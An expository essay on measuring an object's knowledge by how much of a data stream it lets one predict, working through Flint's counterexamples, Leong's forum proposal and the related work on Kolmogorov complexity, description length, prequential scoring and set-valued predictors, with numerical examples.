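# Measuring knowledge by how much of a data stream it predicts, and whether prediction tracks usefulness

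## The proposal and the question it answers

A predictive measure of knowledge rates an agent, or an object such as a book or a map, by how well its information lets someone forecast a sequence of observations. The idea draws on epistemology, the study of knowledge, and on information theory, which supplies the units. Philosophers have mostly asked when a person knows a particular proposition. Their traditional answer was that the person must believe it, have good reason to believe it, and be right, but since the 1960s they have produced many counterexamples to that answer and to its repairs. The question applies only to someone who holds beliefs, and its answer is yes or no. A predictive measure gives an amount, and it can apply to a notebook that nobody is reading.

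The mathematics behind such measures also dates from the 1960s, when Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov independently used the lengths of computer programs to study prediction and information. The proposal is much less developed than the mathematics. Chris Leong sketched it in 2021 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, in reply to a question from the researcher Alex Flint.

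### Flint's question

Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, imagines a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers moving about inside. Someone points to one region and claims that knowledge is accumulating there. Flint asks what would make that claim true at the level of physics, and asks the same about Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. In both cases, whoever tests the claim is given no code book, no boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and no account of where computation is happening.

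Flint suspects that anything with power over its environment must first have knowledge of it, and he wants to recognise machine-learning systems that have acquired more knowledge than their builders expected. His running example is a robot vacuum cleaner that turns out to have a model of human psychology. A system capable of deception could lie when questioned, so he looks for a definition of knowledge that applies to a system's internals. The definition must count anything that exerts goal-directed influence over the future as accumulating knowledge, and it must be stated in physical terms, without "agent" or "computer" as basic concepts. Flint does not ask for a practical detector.

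In the discussion below the post, Flint asked Leong whether there was really no objective difference between an ordinary rock from outer space and an alien artefact inscribed with deep facts about the structure of the universe, in a form any intelligent species could decode. Neither object believes or predicts anything by itself, and both carry traces of a long physical history.

### Four definitions that fail

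*The accumulation of knowledge* (Flint, 2021), a sequence of six posts, tries four definitions and gives a counterexample to each. The simplest definition is that knowledge accumulates in a region when the region comes to look more like the whole system, as a sheet of paper does while a cartographer draws a coastline on it. A map in computer memory is a counterexample, because it can hold the same coastline just as accurately, but someone who inspected the memory cells at one moment would not see a coast in them.

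Mutual information drops the demand for visible likeness. For a region R and its environment E it is

I(R; E) = H(R) + H(E) − H(R, E)

where H, the entropy, is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to pin a configuration down. If an object is equally likely to lie in any of eight places, finding it takes three questions. A computer with the right place in its memory, in whatever format, makes all three unnecessary, and so shares three bits with its surroundings. Unfortunately almost everything shares bits with its surroundings. Photons that bounce off the Earth strike a rock in orbit and leave subatomic marks on its surface, and the rock thereby gains, as Flint points out, enormous mutual information with human affairs. One commenter was content to accept the result and credit the rock with knowledge. Flint replied that he was after something both informative and ready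 for action, and the marks on the rock are only the first of these.

His third definition tries to exclude the rock by counting only information in a digital abstraction layer. Such a layer groups a system's fine-grained physical states so that one can predict which group comes next without knowing the fine detail. The standard example is a computer's ones and zeros. Many arrangements of electrons count as a "one", and the differences between them don't affect what the computer does next. The stray marks on the rock belong to no such layer. But under this definition, a computer that merely records everything its camera sees scores higher than a human who forgets the observations and keeps a working model of the world. Any measure based on mutual information with the environment has this problem, because thinking can turn recordings into a model but cannot add new observations, so it never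 raises the score.

The fourth attempt, Flint's (2021) *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, defines knowledge by behaviour instead of correspondence. The test is to run an agent in one environment for a while, move it to a similar one, and compare its performance with what it would have achieved had it started there. The more its performance suffers, averaged over many such moves, the more it had learned about the first environment. A go-kart whose computer has planned for a right-hand bend will do badly if the bend is switched to a left-hand one at the last moment. A simpler go-kart, which drives straight until it bumps into a wall and then corrects, does no worse after the switch. Fitting it with a data recorder doesn't change that result, so this definition doesn't count the recorder's data as knowledge.

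The test fails when a ship's crew accurately maps a coastline but the ship sinks before anyone acts on the map. By this test, there was no knowledge aboard because no action depended on the map, yet a visitor could have watched the crew making it.

A reader of Flint's post noticed a tension between the verdicts on the ship and the recorder. One could also retrieve the recorder and find accurate recordings on it, so the argument for counting the map as knowledge seems to apply to the recorder too. The reader thought the difference lay in how much computation it takes to get from the stored information to a better decision, which is little for the map and a good deal for raw sensor readings. That seems right, and it gives a fairly specific idea of what is missing. The measure should ignore the format of the information and credit knowledge that nobody uses, but it should somehow give less credit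 when the knowledge takes more effort to extract.

### Streams, programs and forecasts

Leong's answer relies on a few ideas from the theory of computation. A data stream is a sequence of symbols from a fixed finite alphabet, observed one at a time. Take the alphabet {a, b, c} and a stream that begins

a b c a c c a b b a c b …

Every third symbol, counting from the first, is an a. At each of the other positions a coin toss chose between b and c.

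A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape. At each step it reads one cell of the tape, writes a symbol there, and moves one cell left or right. A suitable Turing machine can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. Some Turing machines are universal, which means they can reproduce the behaviour of any other Turing machine if a description of it is written on their tape. Once a single universal machine is fixed, a program is a finite string that this machine runs.

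A predictive program takes the symbols so far as input and outputs something about the next one. The output might be a single symbol. It might be a probability forecast, which assigns a probability to every symbol in the alphabet, with the probabilities adding up to 1. In the example, the best available forecast assigns probability 1 to a at positions 1, 4, 7 and so on, and one half each to b and c everywhere else. Or the output might be the set of symbols that the program leaves open, which here is {a} at positions 1, 4, 7 and so on, and {b, c} at the rest.

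The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the string and then halts. Listing the first 3,000 symbols of the example without using any pattern takes about 4,755 bits, because a free choice among three symbols takes log2 3, or about 1.585, bits. A program that includes the rule about a has to store only the 2,000 coin tosses, at one bit each, plus a short preamble. Hardly any stream of this sort has a much shorter program. The tosses can fall in 2^2000 ways, but fewer than 2^1980 programs are shorter than 1,980 bits, so fewer than one in a million of the possible streams has a program that short. The string "abc" repeated a thousand times has a much shorter program, which needs only the three letters, an instruction to repeat them, and the number 1,000.

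Switching to a different universal machine changes this quantity by at most a constant that does not grow with the string, because a program for one machine can run on the other with a fixed translator placed in front of it. No general procedure finds the shortest program for every string, so anyone who wants actual numbers has to work with upper bounds. Flint's requirements allow such a quantity, because he asked for a definition and expressly gave up on practical detection.

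### Leong's three versions

In his first comment under Flint's post, Leong argued that a collection of particles represents a fact only within some interpretative frame, meaning a scheme for assigning meaning to the particles. One could look for the simplest frame under which a system represents given facts. In practice, though, whether a piece of storage contains knowledge will depend on which frames exist in its environment, and one frame can imitate another, as when a person tries several codes on a secret message. Leong added that the importance of a fact varies greatly with context and goal, and that he was "somewhat skeptical that goal independent knowledge will have a nice definition." Flint agreed that knowledge exists with respect to a goal, and replied with the example of the artefact and the rock.

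Leong made the proposal in his next comment, starting from a simple case. If the task is to reproduce one particular string exactly, one can look for the simplest program that produces it, much as in Kolmogorov complexity, and use that as the measure. This measures the string, not the artefact. Flint objected in his reply that a random string has high Kolmogorov complexity too.

In the second version there are several strings, each worth points according to its importance, and a decoder, the procedure that reads them out of the object. The decoder earns a string's points by including it in its output, with a fixed separator between strings. The final score combines the total points with the Kolmogorov complexity of the decoder; Leong suggests a quotient as one possibility. He does not explain why the decoder's complexity is included, but presumably it shows how much of the message came from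 the decoder rather than the object. Suppose the target is a text of 10,000 bits with no pattern that a program could exploit. If somebody has carved it into a tablet as plain notches, a decoder of a few hundred bits can read it. A decoder could also produce the same text from an ordinary rock, but only by containing nearly all of the 10,000 bits itself.

Leong saw two problems with this version. The strings may contain overlapping information, and somebody has to decide how important each one is. His third version replaces the hand-made list of important strings with a data stream. Each string now encodes a Turing machine that outputs the set of possible symbols at each location in the stream. A string's points equal how much of the stream it allows one to predict. A string that encoded the rule about a in the example stream would earn points at every position, but more where it leaves one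 possible symbol than where it leaves two.

This measure handles the counterexamples to Flint's four definitions better than those definitions do. A map in computer memory scores as well as one on paper, provided a short decoder can read it. The map on the ship keeps its score when the ship sinks, because the measure does not refer to anyone's actions. The rock in orbit scores poorly if extracting any predictive program from its surface requires an enormous decoder, which seems likely, though Leong does not show it. The recorder is harder to classify, because a stored recording does let one "predict" the part of the stream it stores.

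Leong added in brackets that the approach would still need a representation of the universe in which the amount of the stream predicted is roughly equivalent to how useful the predictions are. This condition brings back the doubt about goals from his first comment. The formula no longer includes points for importance, but the choice of stream now has to reflect it. If importance varies with the goal, then presumably the right stream does too.

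### What the comment leaves open

Leong sets all this out in a few short paragraphs of a forum comment and ends by inviting thoughts on the general approach. Leong gives no formula for the third version, proves nothing about it and works through no examples. Flint did not adopt it, and says in his post that the sequence reaches no final answer. Anyone who wants to use the measure has to fill in four things.

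One is the scoring rule, because "how much of the stream" a program predicts has several natural readings, which give different scores even on the example. Over 3,000 symbols, the rule about a fully determines 1,000 positions, or a third of the stream. If we count excluded symbols instead, the rule eliminates two wrong candidates at each of those positions and one at each of the other 2,000, which is 4,000 out of a possible 6,000, or two thirds. Leong also doesn't say what should happen to a program that is usually right but occasionally excludes the symbol that then appears.

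The penalty on the decoder is just as unsettled. If the measure divides points by decoder length, a 100-bit decoder that extracts a string worth 5 points scores 0.05, while a 400-bit decoder that extracts the same string and another worth 3 scores only 0.02, even though it recovers more. Subtracting a length penalty from the points would avoid this problem but would need an exchange rate between points and bits. Chloe Thompson, another commenter under Flint's post, took up Leong's suggestion and proposed to measure what a physical state r contains about a fact x by K(x) − K(x|r), where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x and K(x|r) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given r as input. Thompson soon withdrew the idea, for two good reasons. Program length ignores running time, so a short program that takes a million years to run counts as easy access. The average value of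 the quantity also comes close to ordinary mutual information, which Flint had already rejected. A measure that penalizes only the decoder's length may therefore count the rock as containing knowledge again.

Another problem is overlap. Two programs that both predict every a in the example should not earn those points twice. Leong raised this problem himself for the second version, and it remains in the third.

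The choice of stream probably matters most. Another commenter had proposed that knowledge becomes actionable when its representation is simple enough, and Flint replied with a counterexample. Someone who carves the moon's position into a piece of wood every night produces a very simple representation, but a textbook of Newtonian mechanics contains actionable knowledge in a way that the carving does not. The textbook also scores higher on a predictive measure if the stream includes tides, cannonballs and falling apples. If the stream consists only of lunar positions, the carving may score nearly as well. It may even score higher if the measure counts the decoder's complexity, since reading notches takes a much simpler decoder than reading English and calculus.

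A stream of observations also needs a source, usually some agent's sensors. *ELK Thought Dump*, a post about getting a trained model to report what it knows, uses this point to criticize two theories that treat knowledge as the ability to predict observations. One is Solomonoff's theory of induction, which forecasts a sequence by weighing programs that could have produced it. The other is AIXI, a theoretical agent built on that method. The post accepts predictive accuracy as a way to learn but argues that it is inadequate as a theory of truth, because it leaves no room for truths about people or objects outside the stream, and because agents with different sensors would have private languages that nobody has shown how to translate. Leong's phrase "representation of the universe" suggests that he had something wider in mind than one agent's sensor readings. But someone would have to turn the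 universe into a sequence of symbols, deciding what gets a symbol, how often, and in what order. Flint wanted a definition that presupposes no agent, and it is hard to see who would make those decisions without an agent.

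## Scoring a program by what it predicts and what it costs

The obvious unit for how much of a stream a program predicts is the number of symbols it gets right. In the example stream, every third symbol is an a, and a coin toss picks b or c for each of the others. A program that guesses a at every third position and b everywhere else will get about 2,000 of 3,000 symbols right, compared with about 1,000 for blind guessing.

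Macleod, Pokrovskii and Rachinskii (2009), in *Universal Relationships in Measures of Unpredictability*, rate a stream of zeros and ones by the share of wrong guesses that the best predictor in a given class makes in the long run. The rating depends on the class. An algorithm that computes π predicts its binary digits without error, but a machine with a fixed, finite memory keeps making mistakes.

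Counting correct answers doesn't measure how precise the forecasts are. In a story from *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (Burfoot, 2011), a self-styled shaman challenges a physics lecturer to a forecasting duel. The lecturer calculates that a ball launched by a spring will land after 2 seconds, and the shaman writes down that it will take between 1 and 30. The timer shows 2.134 seconds, and the shaman claims victory because only his forecast was correct.

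Burfoot proposes treating both forecasts as probability distributions and preferring the one that gave more probability to what happened. The lecturer's forecast might be a bell curve centred on 2 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the shaman's is spread evenly over his 29-second range, the lecturer's gave about 35 times as much probability to times near 2.134. These ratios multiply over many throws.

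### From probabilities to bits

Probabilities translate directly into lengths of text. Imagine writing the stream down in zeros and ones for a reader who has the same forecasting program. Each symbol needs a codeword, and no codeword may be the beginning of another, or the reader could not tell where one stops. A codeword of L bits uses up a share 2^−L of all possible bit strings, namely those that begin with it. If 0 stands for a, half of the strings are gone, and b and c have to divide the other half between them, for instance as 10 and 11. Since the shares cannot overlap, the code lengths L(x) of all the symbols x must satisfy

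Σ 2^−L(x) ≤ 1

which is known as Kraft's inequality. The shares therefore behave like probabilities. A code that spends L(x) bits on a symbol in effect forecasts it with probability 2^−L(x), and a forecast that gives a symbol the probability p calls for a codeword of −log2 p bits. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, show that rounding these lengths up to whole bits always gives a workable code. If the symbols really do occur with the forecast probabilities, no other code is shorter by more than one bit on average.

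One bit per symbol would still be a heavy loss on a stream whose symbols are nearly all certain. Arithmetic coding avoids this loss by encoding the whole stream at once. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it in proportion to the forecast for the first symbol, and keeps the piece belonging to the symbol that occurred. It divides that piece in the same way for the next symbol, and repeats this to the end of the stream. The width of the final piece is P, the product of the probabilities forecast for the symbols that occurred. A binary number that singles out this piece needs fewer than −log2 P + 2 bits. The reader runs the same program, makes the same divisions and recovers every symbol. The code length of a stream is therefore the sum of −log2 p over its symbols, plus fewer than two bits.

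In the example stream, the rule about a gives probability 1 to each a, which then takes no bits to encode, and one half to each toss, which takes one bit. The 3,000 symbols take 2,000 bits with the rule and 4,755 bits with a baseline that gives each of the three symbols the same probability. The rule saves 2,755 bits, a figure that depends on the baseline.

Dawid and Vovk's *Prequential probability* describes a gambler who bets against a forecaster at odds the forecaster considers fair. If the gambler bets all the capital each time, divided according to a rival forecast, each symbol multiplies the capital by the rival's probability for that symbol divided by the forecaster's. Against the even baseline, betting by the rule about a triples the capital at every a and raises it by half at every toss. The capital therefore grows by a factor of 6.75, or 2.755 doublings, every three symbols. Over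 the whole stream, the number of doublings equals the number of bits saved.

Bits also distinguish forecasts that lead to identical guesses. Suppose the coin is biased and b comes up in 60 percent of tosses. A program that gives b a probability of 60 percent and one that gives it 99 percent will both guess b every time. But encoding a toss takes 0.97 bits on average with the first forecast and 2.67 with the second, overconfident one, which is worse than the 1.585 bits it takes with no program. If a program gives probability 0 to a symbol that then appears, the code length is infinite, which causes trouble for programs that output sets of possible symbols.

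The two units can even rank two streams differently by predictability. In one stream of 1,000 binary symbols, every other symbol is a 0 and the rest are fair coin tosses. The best guesser gets about 250 symbols wrong. In a second stream of the same length, 11 percent of the symbols are 1s, scattered at random, and always guessing 0 is wrong only 110 times. Yet both streams take about 500 bits to write down. Macleod and colleagues mention more generally that streams can have the same Kolmogorov complexity and different predictability, or the reverse.

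A program that only makes guesses can still help to compress a stream. Schmidhuber (2007) points out in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* that one need only store the symbols the program gets wrong and their positions. For the stream with scattered 1s, specifying which 110 of the 1,000 positions are exceptions takes about 495 bits.

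### Charging for the program

A program that contains the whole stream would save every bit of it, so the saving alone cannot be the score. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, explain the usual remedy with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Alice first sends a description of a model and then the data, encoded with the model's help. This is a two-part code, and its length is

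L(model) + L(data | model)

Alice picks the model that makes the total as small as possible, which is the minimum description length principle. A more detailed model is worth sending only if it shortens the data by more than its own extra length. If the rule about a takes 60 bits, its net saving on the 3,000 symbols is 2,695 bits. The rule shortens the data by about 0.92 bits per symbol, so it has saved more than its own length after 66 symbols.

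A program's cost is in effect the number of bits needed to pick it out from the alternatives. In an example from *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, sender and receiver have agreed on nine codes, and identifying the one in use takes log2 9, or about 3.2, bits. If the list is endless, the sender can still identify the code in position k with about 2 log2 k + 1 bits, so codes further down the list take more bits.

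Leong suggested dividing the points by the complexity instead of subtracting it. (In his version the complexity is the decoder's, but the arithmetic is the same.) Consider a 10-bit program that saves 100 bits and a 400-bit program that saves 1,600:

| | Bits saved | Program length | Quotient | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short program | 100 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Long program | 1,600 | 400 | 4 | 1,200 |

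The short program scores much better on the quotient, and the long one scores much better on the difference. If the stream takes 5,000 bits without help, Alice needs 4,910 bits in total with the short program and 3,800 with the long one. The quotient measures how densely packed the knowledge is, which could matter to someone filling a small memory, since forty such short programs fit into 400 bits and would save 4,000 if their savings did not overlap. But a measure of an object's knowledge should not fall when the object gains another program that saves more bits than it takes up, and the quotient often does. Subtracting length from savings requires an exchange rate, which is one to one here because both are measured in bits.

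There is also a statistical reason to subtract. On pure noise, a given program saves s bits or more with probability at most 2^−s. If no program is the beginning of another, Kraft's inequality applies to the programs too, and adding up the probabilities shows that at least one program reaches a net saving of k bits with probability at most 2^−k. So a net saving of 90 bits is practically never luck. A 1-bit program that saves 5 bits has a higher quotient than the 400-bit program in the table, but its net saving of 4 bits could arise by chance up to one time in sixteen.

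### Charging for the decoder

Leong's third version penalizes only the decoder that reads a program out of an object, not the program itself. If decoders carried no penalty, every rock would contain every prediction, because a decoder can include the program in its own text. Franz, Antonenko and Soletskyi (2019), in *A theory of incremental compression*, face the same problem with functions that rebuild a string from a shorter remainder. They count the function as part of the description, because otherwise one could make the remainder arbitrarily small by moving all the information into the function.

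Even with this deduction, the score can credit the rock for information that is in the decoder. A decoder that ignores the rock and prints the 400-bit program from the table still has a net score of about 1,200 bits. The object's own share is the score minus what the best decoder could achieve without the object. For a single program x and an object in state r, this share is K(x) − K(x|r), the formula that Chloe Thompson proposed under Flint's post. If x has 400 bits and is carved into a tablet that a 100-bit decoder can read, the tablet's share is 300 bits, while the rock's is roughly zero.

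Thompson distinguished two things that can make information hard to use. It may be physically hard to reach, like a map locked in a safe, or it may need more processing, like raw readings from a go-kart's sensors, which require a longer algorithm to work out where a left turn leads. Only the second was meant to lower the score, since a map at the bottom of the ocean should still count. The formula also counts a dot placed on a map at random as knowledge if it happens to match an object's position. Thompson saw this as an advantage, because one can rate an inscribed rock from space without knowing how the inscription got there.

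Thompson withdrew the formula partly because it ignores running time. Suppose r is the product of two secret prime numbers of 1,000 bits each, and x is the smaller of them. K(x) is close to 1,000 bits, but K(x|r) is small because a short program can find x by trying every possible divisor of r. By the formula, then, r contains nearly complete knowledge of x. Yet no known method would find x on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

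Thompson's other reason was that the average is close to ordinary mutual information. Grünwald and Vitányi give bounds for a closely related quantity. If x and r vary together according to a computable probability distribution P, the average differs from mutual information by at most about 2K(P) bits, where K(P) is the length of the shortest program that computes P. Where simple laws govern both the rock and its surroundings, K(P) should be small, so Flint's rock in orbit would presumably regain most of its enormous score.

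*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) uses the same difference, with a trained model as r and a piece of data as x, and calls the result the model's memorisation of x. "Memorisation" seems a better name than "knowledge", because the difference is large whenever the model allows a short description of x, and a stored copy of x does that perfectly.

### Past symbols and fresh ones

Stored copies are a serious problem for Leong's version too, because it subtracts only the length of the decoder, not the length of the stored data. Suppose a recorder has stored the first 3,000 symbols of the example stream and a 200-bit decoder plays them back. As a forecast of those same symbols, the playback gives each one probability 1 and saves all 4,755 bits, for a net score of 4,555. A tablet engraved with the rule about a, also with a 200-bit decoder, scores only 2,555.

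Subtracting the length of the stored string as well reverses the order. The plain recording takes up 4,755 bits, so its net score drops to −200, while the 60-bit rule still scores 2,495. Two-part codes solve the problem this way. But storing a long text then lowers an object's score, which it doesn't do in Leong's version.

Alternatively, the measure could ignore the size of the stored content and score it only on symbols that arrive after it was stored. If the new symbols are unrelated to the recorded ones, the recorder saves nothing, whatever its decoder. If they continue the pattern of the example stream, the rule about a saves another 2,755 bits in the next 3,000 symbols, and the recorder's score depends on its decoder. A decoder that only plays back the recording saves nothing, because the recording has ended. A decoder with a general learning method built in could find the rule in the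 recording, perhaps without being much longer. Raw data would then count as knowledge again unless the measure also limited computing time.

Statisticians have a well-developed version of scoring on fresh symbols. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, called it the prequential approach, a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". The forecaster sees the data so far, commits to a forecast for the next observation, sees that observation, and repeats. Dawid's *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis* includes the rule "No peeping", which requires each forecast to come before its outcome. A further principle is that the evaluation may depend only on the forecasts actually issued and the outcomes. Neither the beauty of the underlying theory nor what the forecaster would have said about a different sequence counts.

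Taken strictly, that principle rules out a penalty for program length, since length is not a feature of the forecasts. A program that has to learn still scores worse than one that already knows, because its early forecasts are poor. In the stream of 1,000 symbols with 110 scattered 1s, a simple learner that has seen n symbols, k of them 1s, gives the next 1 a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). Its code length over the whole stream is about 505 bits, against 500 for a forecaster who knew the 11 percent from the start. The five extra bits come from having to learn that one number. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) gives the general rule that, for well-behaved models of independent data, suitable codes for a model with d adjustable numbers use about (d/2) log2 N more bits over N observations than the best fit in hindsight.

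Yang and colleagues call this loss the regret. In a sequential code, Bob reads each batch of labels and trains on it exactly as Alice does. He ends up with the same network without Alice sending it, so the bits he received must contain the information about the model. Yang and colleagues prove that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained network. On two standard collections of small labelled photographs, the regret also correlated strongly with the networks' error on unseen images (above 0.9). That is encouraging for anyone who has only past data, but the evidence comes from just two image collections, and the unseen images were of the same kind as the training images.

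Scoring only on fresh symbols also has a drawback, since it can give zero to something most people would call knowledge. A ship's log that records where a storm struck last year, for example, scores zero if it doesn't help predict any later symbol. It earns some credit only if the stream includes consequences of the storm, such as the discovery of a wreck.

### What one can actually calculate

For short programs, the constant by which Kolmogorov complexity varies between reference machines can outweigh everything else. Suppose another machine needs a 100-bit translator in front of both programs in the table. The short program's quotient falls from 10 to 0.9 and the long program's from 4 to 3.2, which reverses their order. The differences both fall by 100, to −10 and 1,100, and keep their order. This is another reason to subtract rather than divide, though the short program still goes from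 a gain to a loss because of a choice of machine that has nothing to do with the stream.

Grünwald and Vitányi therefore treat the theory as one about strings of growing length, and say that assigning a definite complexity to one particular string "is not very meaningful." *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) similarly proves that some two-part codes are universal, meaning that they compress every dataset at least as well as any other two-part code, up to a constant that does not depend on the data. A constant of a few hundred bits matters a great deal for a single rule on a tablet, though hardly at all for a stream of a billion symbols.

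There is no general procedure for finding the shortest program. Finding a decoder proves that the net score is at least as high as that decoder's, but no amount of searching proves that a better decoder does not exist. A search could therefore confirm that Flint's robot vacuum cleaner has a model of human psychology, but it could never rule this out. The object's own share of the score is even harder to establish, because calculating it means subtracting the best score possible without the object. A search can only show that this subtracted score is at least a certain amount, so the share has no guaranteed lower limit.

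In practice, people compress the data with an ordinary program such as gzip and use the size of the compressed file as a stand-in. Grünwald and Vitányi defend this for data that suits the compressor.

### Compression as a test of theories

Burfoot proposes to judge scientific theories in this way. In a sequel to the story of the shaman, the lecturer is working on a theory of an exotic quantum effect when an explosion kills her colleague and destroys the only apparatus. She has plenty of old data but cannot produce more, so she cannot test the theory on new predictions. Instead, she turns the theory into a compression program, which shrinks the data from 870 billion bits to 3.3 billion.

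A rival group then publishes a theory with many adjustable parameters that compresses the same data to 2.1 billion bits. But its program is an 800-megabyte file, or about 6.7 billion bits, which brings the total to 8.8 billion. The lecturer's program is tiny, so the total for the lecturer's theory remains 3.3 billion bits. Burfoot derives what he calls the Compression Rate Method from this example. Researchers agree on a large database, and the reigning theory is the one with the smallest combined size of encoded data and program, until a new theory achieves a smaller one.

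The verdict in the story depends on the amount of data. The rival program saves 1.2 billion bits more than the lecturer's, and if it kept saving at that rate, it would make up for its extra length once the database was about 5.6 times as large. The old data are no test of whether it would, because the rivals fitted their parameters to those data. The lecturer still hopes that someone will rebuild the apparatus, and Burfoot offers the method as a way to judge theories in the meantime.

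Burfoot argues that a referee can easily check a claim by looking at the file sizes and making sure that the decoded data match the original. He also argues that compression is more than engineering. Averaged over all possible strings of a given length, no lossless program shortens anything, so a program can succeed on real data only by exploiting something true about them. The PNG image format, for example, makes files 40 to 50 percent smaller by encoding the differences between neighbouring pixels. This works for photographs because neighbouring pixels are usually alike, but it fails for random dots. In Burfoot's account, the value of a theory depends entirely on how well it predicts, though scientists may also hope for practical applications.

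Schmidhuber uses compression to measure progress. He imagines an agent that stores everything it observes and keeps trying to improve its program for compressing that history. Each time it finds a better program, it receives a reward equal to the drop in compressed size. The old and new programs must be compared on the same history, since otherwise a run of dull observations would look like progress. An agent that goes from no program to the 60-bit rule about a would collect 2,695 bits of reward on our 3,000 symbols, and nothing more for continuing to use the rule. It would gain nothing by sitting in the dark, where everything is already compressible, or in front of a screen of white noise, which never becomes compressible. Schmidhuber calls an unusually large drop a discovery. Newton's law, for example, would greatly shorten a compressed record of falling apples.

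The drop in compressed size is closer to Flint's original question, which was about knowledge accumulating, than a score at a single moment is. It could serve as a rate of accumulation, but it would need a boundary around the agent and a record of its observations, and Flint didn't want to assume either. Schmidhuber keeps this curiosity reward separate from the external rewards that the agent gets for reaching its goals. He hopes that knowledge of regularities will help with those later, but in the scheme he assumes that compressing the history is worth doing.

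## Programs that output sets of possible symbols

The programs that Leong proposed under Flint's post output unranked sets of possible symbols instead of probabilities. Much knowledge has this form. English grammar allows "she put the book on the" to continue with "table", "old" or "nearest", but not with "of" or "went", and it doesn't determine which of the permitted words comes next. The rules of chess likewise exclude most ways of moving a piece and let the player choose among the rest. A program that had to output a single symbol could not express such rules.

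Koppel (1991), in *Learning to Predict Non-Deterministically Generated Strings*, studied programs of this kind for streams of zeros and ones. Koppel imagines someone learning a language by asking a native speaker whether potential sentences are grammatical. When the speaker doesn't know, they are too proud to admit it and secretly toss a coin. The learner wants to find out what the speaker knows, so the right program answers each question with 1 for yes, 0 for no, or "coin", which amounts to the set {0, 1}.

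### Two encodings

One way to build a set-valued program is to enlarge its output alphabet so that each non-empty subset of the original symbols has its own output symbol. An alphabet of k symbols has 2^k − 1 such subsets, so a program for {a, b, c} reads the history and prints one of seven outputs. The empty set is excluded because some symbol always comes next.

The other way is a program that takes a history and a candidate symbol and outputs "allowed" or "excluded". *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade, 2025) uses this encoding for formal languages, which are sets of strings that obey fixed rules. A symbol is allowed after a given beginning if at least one string in the language continues that way. For some languages, a machine with a finite number of states can check this. It excludes a symbol if reading it would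 lead to a dead state, from which no further input can complete a valid string. Language models often generate text from such sets too. Top-k sampling, for example, draws the next token (a word or part of a word) only from a fixed number of the most probable candidates.

A short wrapper can convert either encoding into the other. It builds the set by running the allowed-or-excluded program once for every symbol, and it classifies a symbol by checking whether the set contains it. The choice of encoding therefore changes the program's length by at most a constant. The conversion requires only that the allowed-or-excluded program allow at least one symbol after every history it permits.

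A set-valued program defines a tree in which each path is a stream the program permits. The tree starts with one branch for each symbol in the first set, and each branch then splits into one branch for each symbol permitted next. In the example stream, the rule about a gives one branch (the a), then two (b and c), then two again, so there are 4 paths after three symbols. After 3,000 symbols there are 2^2000 paths, out of 3^3000 possible streams of that length. Koppel's simplest example is a program that outputs 1 at every fourth position and "coin" elsewhere. Each infinite sequence of tosses gives a different stream, so this short program permits infinitely many.

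The tree has gaps if the program sometimes runs forever. A program that never produces an output has excluded no symbols, so it seems natural to count the missing output as the full set, which makes the program useless at that position but does no other harm. But no observer can always tell whether a program will run forever or just needs more time. Koppel therefore sets a time limit g(n) for the first n symbols. Without it, a search through possible programs could get stuck on one that never halts.

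A deadline also makes the encodings less equivalent. By the deadline, an allowed-or-excluded program may have ruled out a while still working on b, which leaves {b, c} as the possible symbols. A program that prints whole sets outputs nothing until it finishes.

One of Koppel's example programs has a deadline of g(n) steps for calculating the answer to a yes-or-no question about the number n. It outputs the answer, or "coin" if it runs out of time. With a longer deadline, it outputs "coin" less often. Koppel concludes that limits on computing power are limits on the ability to detect structure. The same tablet or notebook can therefore score higher on a measure of knowledge when the deadline is longer.

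### Bits saved by a correct set

Without a program, writing down one of k symbols takes log2 k bits. If a program correctly narrows the choice to a set S with |S| members, a reader who has the same program only needs to learn which member occurred, and that takes log2 |S| bits. The program therefore saves

log2 k − log2 |S| = log2(k/|S|)

bits. Take the alphabet {0, 1, 2, 3}. The forecast "the next symbol is odd" corresponds to the set {1, 3} and saves one of the two bits. Naming the right symbol alone saves both, and the full set saves none.

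This code in effect gives every member of S the same probability, although the program's output does not imply that they are equally frequent. An even split is cautious because any other split gives some member a probability below 1/|S|, which reduces the saving if that member appears. So log2(k/|S|) is the largest saving that a correct set can guarantee.

On the example stream, the rule about a saves 1.585 bits at each a and 0.585 bits at each toss. The total is 2,755 bits, the same as the corresponding probability forecast saves, and is 58 percent of the stream's length without help. Counting fully determined positions gave one third, and counting excluded symbols gave two thirds.

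The total also equals log2(3^3000/2^2000), the logarithm of the number of all streams divided by the number of permitted ones. This shortcut works only if every path branches equally often. Suppose a program for two binary symbols requires the second to be 0 if the first is 0, but allows either symbol if the first is 1. It permits three of the four possible streams (00, 10 and 11), so counting streams gives each a saving of log2(4/3), or about 0.42 bits. Scored symbol by symbol, 00 saves one bit and the other two save nothing. The symbol-by-symbol score suits a data stream better, because counting streams requires knowing where the stream will end.

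Neither method rewards a program just for being right. Koppel points out that no sequence of observations could refute a program that always outputs the full set of symbols. Searching for a program that the data haven't contradicted is therefore useless. Koppel's algorithm instead compares programs by their length plus the number of coin tosses needed to reproduce the stream, which is a two-part code.

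In a worked example, every fourth bit is a 1 and coin tosses decide the others, but by chance the stream begins with fifty 1s. Koppel gives five candidate programs arbitrary lengths. The algorithm treats the first 13 bits as random and then predicts only 1s up to the 50th. The next bit is a 0, so the algorithm switches to "fifty 1s, then random". No later bit contradicts this hypothesis, but at the 172nd bit the algorithm replaces it with a program that prints 48 1s and then applies the rule about every fourth bit. That program had given the shorter description since the 80th bit, but the algorithm takes longer to adopt it because it also takes into account how close each program came to the shortest description at every earlier stage.

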